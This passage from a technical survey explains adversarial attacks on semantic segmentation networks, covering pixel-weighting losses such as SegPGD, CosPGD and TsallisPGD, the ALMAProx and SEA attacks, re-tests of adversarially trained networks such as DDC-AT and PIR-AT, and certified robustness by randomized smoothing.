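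Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, described this competition early on. In their targeted attacks, pixels that already had the target label still contributed gradients that raised the network's confidence in that label, and these could cancel the gradients of pixels that had yet to change. They therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicted its target label with a probability above 0.75.

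The conflict can also show up in the final label map. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) attacked a photograph from Pascal VOC with PGD and with a later variant. After 40 steps, both attacks had given most of the picture the label of one class that was present in it, so the region where that class appeared was still labelled correctly. Pushing pixels towards one class produces errors everywhere except where that class belongs, and changing the remaining pixels requires pushing them away from it.

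### Cross-entropy and the pixels already wrong

For one pixel with true class y and probability p for that class, the cross-entropy is −log p. Written in terms of the scores, it is

ℓ = −u_y + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is p − 1 for the true class and pₖ for every other class k. The pedestrian pixel with scores of 3 for person, 2 for road and 0 for car has probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so its gradient is (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035).

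The squared length of this gradient is

‖∇ᵤ ℓ‖² = (1 − p)² + Σ_{k≠y} pₖ²

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p. Their sum of squares is smallest when they share it evenly, which gives (1 − p)²/(K − 1) for K classes. It is never more than 1 − p, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger. Croce and colleagues therefore obtain

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇ᵤ ℓ‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

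Both bounds rise as p falls. The upper bound can be tightened to 2(1 − p)², because the sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum. The length of the gradient is therefore between 1 − p and √2(1 − p) for any number of classes.

For example, three pixels in a three-class problem might have true-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01, with the two wrong classes sharing the remaining probability evenly. The first pixel is confidently right, the second is barely right, with 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3, and the third is clearly wrong. Their values of (1 − p)² are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.98, so the confident pixel supplies about 0.7% of the total and the wrong pixel supplies 73%. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, because the attack adds up the gradients themselves. Measured by gradient length, the shares are 6% and 59%, but an attacker still needs the confident pixel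 to contribute more than the one that is already wrong.

Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. Lowering the wrong pixel's correct-class probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6 without changing any label. Lowering the confident pixel's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, where its label would flip, raises the loss by only 1.1. An attack can therefore keep increasing the loss for many steps while the label map stays the same. This doesn't matter when attacking an image classifier, because the attack succeeds once the single label is wrong.

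These bounds do not constrain the other factor in the chain rule, ∇ₓ uᵢₖ. A confident pixel whose scores are very sensitive to the image could still outweigh a wrong pixel whose scores hardly change, so measurements are needed to tell whether wrong pixels dominate. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded the loss during attacks on a PSPNet and found that misclassified pixels made up most of it.

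Comparing targeted and untargeted attacks gives stronger evidence. A targeted attack lowers −log p′, where p′ is the probability of the target class. Its gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p′, so cross-entropy puts the most effort into the pixels furthest from their target and almost none into those that have reached it. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) looked for the smallest budget at which PGD with cross-entropy could change 99% of the pixels in a Cityscapes image. Against a DeepLabV3+ network, the untargeted attack failed at every budget tested on at least half of the images, while the targeted attack, which aimed at a typical street layout, succeeded at a median budget of 3.5/255. Yet the targeted task was harder for the best attack in the same comparison, which needed a perturbation nearly five times as large for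 it as for the untargeted task.

### Leaving out the wrong pixels

The simplest remedy is a mask. Masked cross-entropy, one of the losses that Croce and colleagues use, counts a pixel only while its label is correct:

ℓ_masked = −log p if the pixel is labelled correctly, and 0 otherwise

In the three-pixel example, excluding the misclassified pixel raises the confidently correct pixel's share from 0.7% to 2.7%. The barely correct pixel gets the remaining 97%, because cross-entropy still gives the most weight to the least certain of the correct pixels.

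A mask, like DAG's active set, drops a pixel from the sum once its label flips, so a later step made for other pixels can flip it back. The pixel then returns to the sum, and the attack can oscillate. Pixels can also revert in attacks that don't use gradients. *SegPAR* (2026), a black-box method that learns which pixels to change, replaces the usual reward function because it still gave a positive reward when pixels reverted to their original class.

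Gu and colleagues' attack, SegPGD, starts with a mask and gradually removes it. It splits the loss into a sum over correctly labelled pixels and a sum over wrongly labelled ones:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_{correct} ℓᵢ + λ/N · Σ_{wrong} ℓᵢ

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In an attack of 100 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, so wrong pixels do not count. At step 51, λ is 0.25, and a correct pixel counts three times as much as a wrong one. At the last step, λ is 0.495 and the attack is practically plain PGD, because weighting both sums equally does not change the signs of the gradient. The attack flips as many labels as possible in the early steps, then keeps them flipped in the later ones.

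Gu and colleagues report that keeping λ at 0 throughout works poorly because flipped pixels revert, and that a fixed value between 0 and 0.5 does not always help either. Logarithmic and exponential schedules did about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape of the schedule seems to matter little.

The SegPGD paper also includes what it calls a convergence analysis. In the first step, SegPGD ignores pixels that the network mislabels even on the clean image. These pixels will mostly stay wrong, so the step can target only the correctly labeled ones and should flip more labels than PGD. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because it assumes that small changes to the image rarely correct the network's clean-image errors, and it gives no guarantee about later steps, where pixels can revert.

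### Weights that vary with confidence

A mask gives the same weight to a pixel whose correct class has probability 0.9 as to one at 0.4, as long as both are labeled correctly. A pixel's weight then changes abruptly when its label flips. Several later losses use a weight that changes gradually instead.

CosPGD, the attack of Agnihotri and colleagues, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The correct answer is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the cosine reduces to

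w = p / √(Σₖ pₖ²)

For the pedestrian pixel, the weight w is 0.705/0.752, or 0.94. In the three-pixel example, the weights are 0.997, 0.69 and 0.014. A targeted attack measures w against the target and uses 1 − w as the weight, so pixels that already match the target count least. The method also works for tasks such as estimating motion between two video frames, where predictions are never simply right or wrong and SegPGD's split between correct and incorrect pixels does not apply.

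If the gradient also runs through the CosPGD weight w, the attack maximises w · (−log p), which peaks near p = 0.4 when two classes compete. The attack would then push a pixel already below that value back towards the correct label. Treating w as a constant at each step avoids this. Croce and colleagues describe CosPGD with a sigmoid, which squashes each score separately, instead of the original softmax. The sigmoid would lower the pedestrian pixel's weight from 0.94 to 0.69, so a comparison using one version may not hold for the other.

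Agnihotri and colleagues prove that when the scores change, the weight changes by at most a constant multiple of that change. Their proof assumes that every continuously differentiable function has this property. Not all do, but softmax does. The result covers only the weight, so whether the whole attack runs more steadily has to be measured. Over 100 steps against a DeepLabV3, the gradient changed direction less often with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD. The step-to-step change in SegPGD's gradient also grew during the attack.

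Croce and colleagues took a different route and replaced cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(e ‖ m), with m = (p + e)/2

In this formula p stands for the full list of predicted probabilities, e is the correct answer as a list of zeros and a single 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ) for two distributions a and b. The loss can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so no pixel can raise it indefinitely. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

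w = ½ · p · log(1 + 1/p)

where p is again the true-class probability. This weight is 0.34 at p = 0.9 and 0.25 at p = 0.4, and it falls to 0.02 at p = 0.01. As p approaches zero it vanishes. In image classification that would be a defect, because the gradient would disappear exactly where a prediction was most wrong and most in need of correction. In an attack on many pixels, it moves the effort away from those that need no more of it.

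With TsallisPGD, Matyasko and colleagues made the weighting adjustable. Their loss has a parameter q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is simply 1 − p, and its sum over all pixels is a smooth version of the number of errors. The derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), while that of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing one by the other shows that the Tsallis gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times p^(1−q). The squared length is therefore at least

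K/(K − 1) · p^(2(1−q)) · (1 − p)²

This expression is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1 and has a single peak in between. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 2(1 − q)/p = 2/(1 − p), and so

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.5 for q = 0 and at 0 for q = 1. The formula locates the peak of the lower bound, not of the gradient itself. The two peaks coincide when the wrong classes are equally likely, as in the three-pixel example.

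The next table gives each pixel's share of the summed squared gradient lengths in that example, with CosPGD's weight held constant.

| Loss | Correct, p = 0.9 | Correct, p = 0.4 | Wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 26.7% | 72.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy; SegPGD at the start | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0% |
| SegPGD halfway | 2.1% | 75.2% | 22.7% |
| CosPGD | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 4.7% | 93.2% | 2.2% |
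| Tsallis, q = 0 | 12.3% | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0.0% |

All the replacement losses put less weight on pixels that are already misclassified, but most of them shift that weight to pixels that are about to flip. Only the Tsallis loss with a strongly negative q concentrates on pixels that the network still classifies correctly with high confidence.

The full attack raises q evenly from −2 to 1 over its 300 steps. The peak falls slowly from 0.75 to 0.5 over the first 200 steps, then drops to zero over the last 100. Like SegPGD, the attack ends with plain cross-entropy, so wrong pixels that might revert count again.

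### The best weighting has to be found by testing

The formulas show only which pixels a loss favours, and the evidence on which pixels an attacker should favour is mixed. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that works in the opposite order to TsallisPGD. It starts with pixels that the network labels correctly but with low confidence, often at the edges of objects, and then spreads to the stable regions. Changing the easy pixels first is meant to stop the network from using them as context to correct its labels elsewhere.

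Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of q on three networks trained to resist attacks, and no single value was best in every case. On Pascal VOC and ADE20K, the value that lowered pixel accuracy most was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255, so larger budgets favoured more confident pixels. On Cityscapes, where the budgets were much smaller, the best value rose from −2 to −1 as the budget grew.

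Croce and colleagues suggested a reason for the first pattern. With a large budget, flipped pixels are far from the point where they would flip back, so an attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, they stay close to that point and the attack must still account for them, which favours a loss such as Jensen-Shannon. The researchers call this explanation a conjecture, and the Cityscapes results do not fit it well.

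Trying several fixed values of q and keeping the most damaging result for each image did more damage than using any one value throughout, in all nine combinations of network and budget. Matyasko and colleagues infer that different values expose different groups of pixels. Since the selection was made image by image, the result is more direct evidence that the best weighting differs between images. This result motivated the sweep over q, but the sweep's endpoints, −2 and 1, came from comparing six candidates on validation data, not from the theory.

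Some of these losses also behave similarly despite their different formulas. The same lower bound, applied to the Jensen-Shannon weight, peaks near p = 0.32, close to the peak for the Tsallis loss with q = 0.5. In Matyasko and colleagues' tests, pixel accuracies after attacks with these two losses differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the Pascal VOC network and at most two points on the others.

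Besides the weighting problem, Croce and colleagues saw attacks get stuck with every loss they tried, although a large enough budget always broke the network. They therefore start with twice the intended budget, reduce it to one and a half times, and finish at the intended one, shrinking the perturbation to fit each new budget. With 300 steps, the three stages take 90, 90 and 120. On the network they studied most closely, this worked better in almost every case than spending all 300 steps at the final budget or restarting from three random points.

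### Attacking the mIoU directly

All the losses so far count every pixel equally, as pixel accuracy does. An attack on mIoU has to give more weight to rare classes, but mIoU is hard to use as a loss. Benchmarks calculate it over the whole test set at once, so the effect of one image on the score depends on all the others.

Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only make a fraction larger, so for each class s

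IoUₛ = TPₛ / (TPₛ + FPₛ + FNₛ) ≤ TPₛ / (TPₛ + FNₛ) = TPₛ / Nₛ

Nₛ is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, so the right-hand side is the share of them that the network labels correctly. Averaging over the K classes, and splitting TPₛ into the contributions TPₛᵢ of the individual images, gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σᵢ Σₛ TPₛᵢ / Nₛ

The right-hand side is a sum over images, so an attack can lower it one image at a time. Each correctly classified pixel of class s adds 1/(K · Nₛ) to the sum.

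In the toy image of six road pixels, three car pixels and one person pixel, each correct road pixel adds 1/18 to the bound, each car pixel 1/9 and the person pixel 1/3. If the person pixel is labelled as road, the bound is 67% but the true mIoU is 62%, because the bound leaves out the false positive for road. In general, the bound does not count the extra damage an error does to the class that wrongly gains the pixel, but if the bound reaches zero, mIoU must also be zero.

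The actual loss is masked cross-entropy divided by Nₛ. The attack counts class sizes on the training set, so it uses nothing from the test set. On Pascal VOC, where most pixels are background, a pixel of an average-sized object class weighs about 60 times as much as a background pixel. Replacing the count of correct pixels with cross-entropy is a further approximation, so a step that raises this loss may not lower the bound.

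Combining several attacks raises the same difficulty. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) of Croce and colleagues runs PGD three times, once each with the masked, class-balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. For pixel accuracy, it keeps the result with the lowest accuracy for each image. For mIoU, finding the lowest value would mean searching every possible selection of results across the test set. SEA instead starts with the attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, then swaps in another attack's result for an image whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. The mIoU usually stops falling after 5 to 10 rounds, possibly above the true minimum.

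### The smallest perturbation that is enough

A fixed budget leads to the question of how many labels an attack can change within it. Rony and colleagues ask instead how small a perturbation can be if it has to change every label:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ such that every pixel of x + δ gets a wrong label

To flip every pixel, a perturbation must meet one misclassification condition per pixel, which makes more than two million conditions for a full-size Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels. The perturbed image must also stay within the valid range of colour values. Minimum-norm attacks on classifiers have only one misclassification condition, and a common method is to add it to the objective as a penalty and find the right penalty weight by trial. Searching for two million weights this way is impractical.

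Their attack, ALMAProx, adjusts all the weights as it runs. It first expresses each condition as a number that must fall below zero:

(u_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The pedestrian pixel's value is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 0.33. Dividing by the spread of the scores keeps this value the same if every score is multiplied by ten, so a network does not look more robust merely because it is more confident. Each pixel's weight is a multiplier that rises while the network labels the pixel correctly and falls once the label is wrong. SegPGD and its successors use a fixed rule to set a pixel's weight from its current prediction, whereas ALMAProx builds it up from the pixel's history during the attack.

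Each of its 500 iterations takes a gradient step on the penalties, which pushes labels towards errors, and then a proximal step, which shrinks the perturbation. The proximal step picks the new perturbation that minimizes a combination of its size and its distance from the current one. Ordinary gradient descent reduces the maximum norm poorly because only the largest entries affect that norm. The proximal step instead cuts all large entries down to a common ceiling. If three entries are 5, 4 and 1 and the step has strength 3, the ceiling is 3 and the entries become 3, 3 and 1. The total removed, 2 + 1, equals the strength.

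A few hard-to-flip pixels could force the whole perturbation to grow, so Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong. As it runs, the attack gradually drops the hardest pixels until it has dropped 1% of the labelled pixels. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. It is also more lenient than it sounds, because 1% of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, so an attack can count as successful even if a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and 210 high keeps the correct label.

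For the DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, the untargeted perturbations had a median size of 0.24/255, and none exceeded 0.55/255. DAG needed 8/255 to succeed on about three quarters of the images. Tiny perturbations that flip nearly every pixel therefore exist, but the competition between pixels makes them hard to find. Rounding to 8 bits would erase most of these perturbations, which Rony and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

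Results from the two formulations are hard to compare. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* combines ten attacks at a budget of 8/255 and includes ALMAProx by shrinking any perturbation that exceeds the budget. A shrunken perturbation may no longer change 99% of the labels, and one that was already under the budget leaves part of it unused.

Croce and colleagues reversed the comparison by using ALMAProx's own criterion. The attacks performed similarly on an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained one, with a budget of 32/255, ALMAProx failed to change 99% of the pixels in 77% of the images, while PGD with masked cross-entropy succeeded on all of them in fewer steps.

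## Re-tests of networks trained to resist

Stronger attacks also lowered the scores of networks trained to resist them. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Several networks trained this way looked robust when they first appeared, but in re-tests at the common budget of 8/255, some did no better than ordinary networks. The best ones protected large objects much better than small ones. Other work proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change a pixel's label, but so far the proofs cover only very small perturbations.

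### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the training images x and their label maps y. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so a few steps of PGD approximate it. At every update, the training program attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It has to compute new perturbations each time because the old ones were fitted to earlier weights.

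Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Croce and colleagues point out that training with k attack steps therefore takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With five steps, 50 epochs (passes through the training set) take as much computation as 300 ordinary ones.

A segmentation network consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns the features into a label map. Developers usually take the backbone from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To reduce the computation needed for training, Croce and colleagues took it from a classifier that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, and called the method PIR-AT. The decoder still starts from random weights.

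The table shows results on Pascal VOC for a UPerNet segmentation network with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. All runs trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The cost column counts ordinary training epochs and excludes training the ImageNet classifier, since robust ones can be downloaded. The last three columns give mIoU.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
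|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

Adversarial training with two attack steps for 50 epochs produced no robustness with an ordinary backbone, although the same recipe is enough for an ImageNet classifier. Using a robust backbone with the same training raised mIoU at 4/255 from 0.1% to 60.8%. With five attack steps, the robust backbone reached roughly the same robustness in 50 epochs as the ordinary backbone did in 300.

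Croce and colleagues also tried training with the losses they had designed for their attacks, but these did no better than cross-entropy. Those losses give little weight to badly misclassified pixels, which a network in training has to learn from.

### DDC-AT and PIR-AT under the same attacks

DDC-AT, an earlier method by Xu, Zhao and Jia (2021), adds extra branches to the network during training to handle attacked pixels. Half of the images in each training batch are clean. The resulting PSPNet scores about 76% mIoU on clean Pascal VOC images, matching an ordinary network, and it also appeared to resist attacks.

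Under SEA, an ensemble that keeps the most damaging of three attacks, this network's pixel accuracy fell to 0.2% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. At 2/255, CosPGD alone left 7.1% and SegPGD alone left 3.9%, so testing with only one of them would have made the network look slightly robust.

The PIR-AT network with five attack steps kept 71.7% pixel accuracy and 34.6% mIoU at 8/255. The accuracy sounds better than it is, because labelling every Pascal VOC pixel as background would score about 75% under any attack. The network's mIoU is far higher than that labelling would achieve, but less than half of its clean score.

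DDC-AT does give some protection at very small budgets. Matyasko and colleagues used TsallisPGD to attack the Cityscapes versions of DDC-AT and an ordinary PSPNet with a budget of 0.25/255. DDC-AT kept 62.9% pixel accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 7.2%. At 1/255, which is a single step of an 8-bit image, DDC-AT's accuracy fell to 4.1%.

### Ten attacks on 22 networks

Robust image classifiers are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. The published robust segmentation networks seemed to have lost almost no accuracy, which made Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity suspect that the robustness tests were too weak. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, they ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained networks at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image.

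Four of the attacks came from an early version of SEA. Another four were ALMAProx, the related PDPGD, and two versions of DAG with different step sizes. Halmosi and colleagues added two of their own, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, which replace PGD's fixed steps with steps from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each input value.

Of the 22 networks, four were trained with DDC-AT, eight with plain PGD, eight with SegPGD and two with PIR-AT. Gu and colleagues had not released the networks they trained with SegPGD, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the original code. They also trained versions of the PGD and SegPGD networks on attacked images only, instead of the usual equal mix of attacked and clean images.

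The table gives the results for PSPNet, with the clean score first and the score under attack second.

| Training | Attacked share | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 91.9 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
| PGD | 50% | 91.2 / 0.5 | 66.7 / 0.1 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 61.9 / 0.0 |
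| SegPGD | 50% | 88.2 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| PGD | 100% | 79.3 / 39.3 | 24.3 / 5.4 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 32.7 / 16.4 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

Every network trained on half-clean batches collapsed. The PGD and SegPGD networks differed from the versions that kept some accuracy only in the share of attacked images, so the clean half must be responsible for their collapse. Training only on attacked images is not enough to prevent collapse, though, since Croce and colleagues' two-step network with an ordinary backbone was trained that way and also failed.

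Gu and colleagues reported that their SegPGD-trained PSPNet scored 17.0% mIoU on Pascal VOC under a 100-step SegPGD attack at 8/255. The retrained version scored almost zero against the ten attacks. The original network is not public and may have been somewhat better, but the lower score is more likely due to the stronger test.

The networks trained only on attacked images performed much worse on clean ones. Their clean accuracy of 79% on Pascal VOC is only a few points above what they would score by labelling every pixel as background. The SegPGD version had mainly learned to recognise the background and to keep doing so under attack. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background pixels, it labelled 38% of the remaining pixels correctly on clean images and 9% under attack.

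Measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. On Cityscapes, a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT scored 49.6% on clean images, using a version of mIoU that averages over images. DAG with the smaller step size lowered the score only to 45.3%, which would make the network look robust, but PAdam-Cos lowered it to 0.6%. PAdam-Cos tended to be the strongest attack against ordinary networks, while the attacks from SEA did better against the more robust ones.

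### Whether PIR-AT counts as robust

Croce and colleagues present their PIR-AT networks as robust, with state-of-the-art results. Halmosi and colleagues tested two of these networks and found them the best of the 22, but concluded that they cannot be considered significantly robust. The two groups got similar measurements but disagree about how to calculate mIoU. For the version with the slightly larger ConvNeXt-S backbone, Croce and colleagues measured 71.0% pixel accuracy at 8/255, and Halmosi and colleagues measured 70.6%.

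Besides the usual mIoU, which pools all test images, Halmosi and colleagues computed an IoU for each class in each image and averaged those. They call the two scores class-wise and image-wise mIoU:

class-wise = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σₙ TP_cn / Σₙ (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

image-wise = (1/NC) Σₙ Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

Here c runs over the C classes and n over the N images.

Suppose one photograph shows a bird that fills 90,000 pixels and another shows a bird that fills 1,000. An attack makes the network miss 10,000 pixels of the large bird and all of the small one, but adds no false bird pixels. The class-wise IoU for birds is 80,000/91,000, or 88%. The image-wise score is the average of 89% and 0%, or 44%.

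Class-wise and image-wise mIoU can give very different pictures of how well a network resists attack. At 8/255, the PIR-AT network with the ConvNeXt-T backbone kept a class-wise mIoU of 32.8%, but its image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. The PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images has almost the same image-wise score under attack, 13.3%, but its class-wise score is 5.9%, less than a fifth of the PIR-AT network's.

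Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias in the PIR-AT networks, which are robust on the largest objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images support this explanation. In one pair, the attacks delete small birds completely but leave much of a large bird intact.

Size is probably only part of the explanation. Under the image-wise formula, a class that does not occur in an image scores zero if even one pixel is given its label. An attack that causes a few pixels in a photograph of a bird to be labelled as sheep, bottle and train adds three zeros to the average, even if the bird is still labelled correctly. The same pixels would barely change the class-wise score. Measuring accuracy separately for small and large objects would show how much each effect contributes.

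The perturbation budget also matters. Croce and colleagues trained their network against perturbations of up to 4/255, and attacks at that budget lowered its class-wise mIoU from 75.2% to 64.9%. Halmosi and colleagues tested only at 8/255, twice the training budget.

PIR-AT clearly offers real protection, unlike DDC-AT at these budgets. Whether that protection is enough depends on what the labels are for. If a program estimates how much of a photograph is grass, the class-wise score is a fair guide. A car has to recognise a pedestrian who is still far away and covers few pixels, so the low image-wise score and the vanished birds matter more.

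### Seventy-six standard networks

Most networks in use have had no adversarial training. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports the broadest test of such networks, covering 76 checkpoints, from the 2015 U-Net to recent transformers. For each one, the benchmark takes the lowest mIoU across three 20-step attacks: PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD.

Almost all of the networks failed completely against perturbations of up to 8/255 under the maximum norm. Their benchmark scores were too close to zero to show any relationship with architecture, size or performance on clean images.

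Mask2Former, a transformer design, seemed slightly more robust than the other networks. Its output does not allow a separate loss for each pixel, so only plain PGD could be used against it. In a second test, with a smaller budget of 2/255 but 40 steps, Mask2Former dropped to 0.35% mIoU, below the 3.8% of a SegFormer network. The benchmark paper concludes that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust.

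The networks held up better under the Euclidean norm, which limits the total length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry:

‖δ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ δᵢ² )

Under Euclidean-norm attacks, networks with better clean scores also tended to resist better, and large SegFormer and InternImage networks kept part of their performance. Scores were higher than under maximum-norm attacks, but this may be because the Euclidean attacks were much weaker. The benchmark gives the Euclidean budget as 64. Its software writes 8/255 as 8, so 64 presumably means 64/255, or 0.25. Changing every colour value of a 512 × 512 image by 8/255, as the maximum-norm budget allows, produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 28, about 110 times the Euclidean budget.

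### The best figures in 2026

Matyasko and colleagues published the most recent comparison of attacks in May 2026, together with TsallisPGD. It covers seven networks at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. In each setting, they ran six attacks for 300 steps each and ranked them from 1 (most damaging) to 6 (least damaging). The table gives the average ranks.

| Attack | Rank by accuracy | Rank by mIoU |
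|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| PGD with masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| PGD with Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

TsallisPGD was the best or joint best attack in 16 settings by accuracy and 13 by mIoU, but the margins were often small. Against PIR-AT on Pascal VOC at 8/255, TsallisPGD left 39.0% mIoU and SegPGD 39.1%, while plain PGD left 45.8%. The SEA ensemble had already reduced this network to 34.6% mIoU, so a better single attack does not replace a combination of several.

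*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, published in January 2026 by Song, Zhou and colleagues, introduced EroSeg-AT, which trains networks on perturbations from the EroSeg attack. The attack spreads from low-confidence pixels to more stable ones. With seven attack steps in training, a DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC scored 71.5% mIoU on clean images and 26.6% after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same network trained with ordinary PGD scored 65.8% and 25.1%. On Cityscapes, EroSeg-AT scored 25.4% under the same attack, also higher than the competing methods.

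Those tests were mild, because Song and colleagues used only the CW attack and PGD with 10 and 20 steps, not SEA or any other ensemble. Going from 10 to 20 steps of PGD cut the Pascal VOC score from 39.9% to 26.6%, so more steps would very likely cut it further. The training loss also combines clean and attacked images, and the networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested, which were trained half on clean images, had looked robust until they faced stronger attacks. PIR-AT kept 45.8% on the same dataset and budget after 300 steps of PGD, although with a more modern backbone.

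Matyasko and colleagues still used PIR-AT networks as the strongest robust models for Pascal VOC and ADE20K in their comparison. The next table lists the networks with the highest mIoU under an ensemble of attacks. The ensemble is SEA for the first three rows and the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues for Cityscapes. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then class-wise mIoU.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
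|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | PIR-AT, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S | 93.1 / 76.6 | 89.1 / 66.0 | 71.0 / 36.4 |
| ADE20K | PIR-AT, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| ADE20K | PIR-AT, Segmenter with ViT-S | 69.1 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |
| Cityscapes | SegPGD on attacked images only, DeepLabv3 | 84.0 / 33.3 | – | 68.8 / 20.7 |

Only the Pascal VOC network combines good clean performance with substantial robustness, and only up to about 4/255. The ADE20K network, which has to distinguish 150 classes, loses nearly half of its mIoU at 4/255 and most of it at 8/255. The Cityscapes network loses the smallest share of its mIoU, but its score on clean images is only half that of an ordinary DeepLabv3.

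### Labels that provably cannot change

All these scores are upper limits, which a better attack may lower, as happened with DDC-AT. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation up to a certain length can change a pixel's label. According to *RRISE* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, such a guarantee holds whatever the source of the perturbation, while defences without one remain open to attacks designed to get around them.

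Exact verification methods, which work through a network's calculations layer by layer, are too slow for large segmentation networks. The most widely used alternative, randomised smoothing, only requires running the network on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. Each pixel's final label is the one it receives most often across these copies.

Suppose the pedestrian pixel comes out as person in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies, where τ is at least one half. Then person remains the most frequent label for every perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to

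R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674, and with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.17.

The formula follows from how far the attacker can shift the noise. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. In the worst case, the share of copies labelled person falls from τ to

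Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ equals R. Up to that point, no other class can have a majority, regardless of the network's internals.

### Why some pixels get no label

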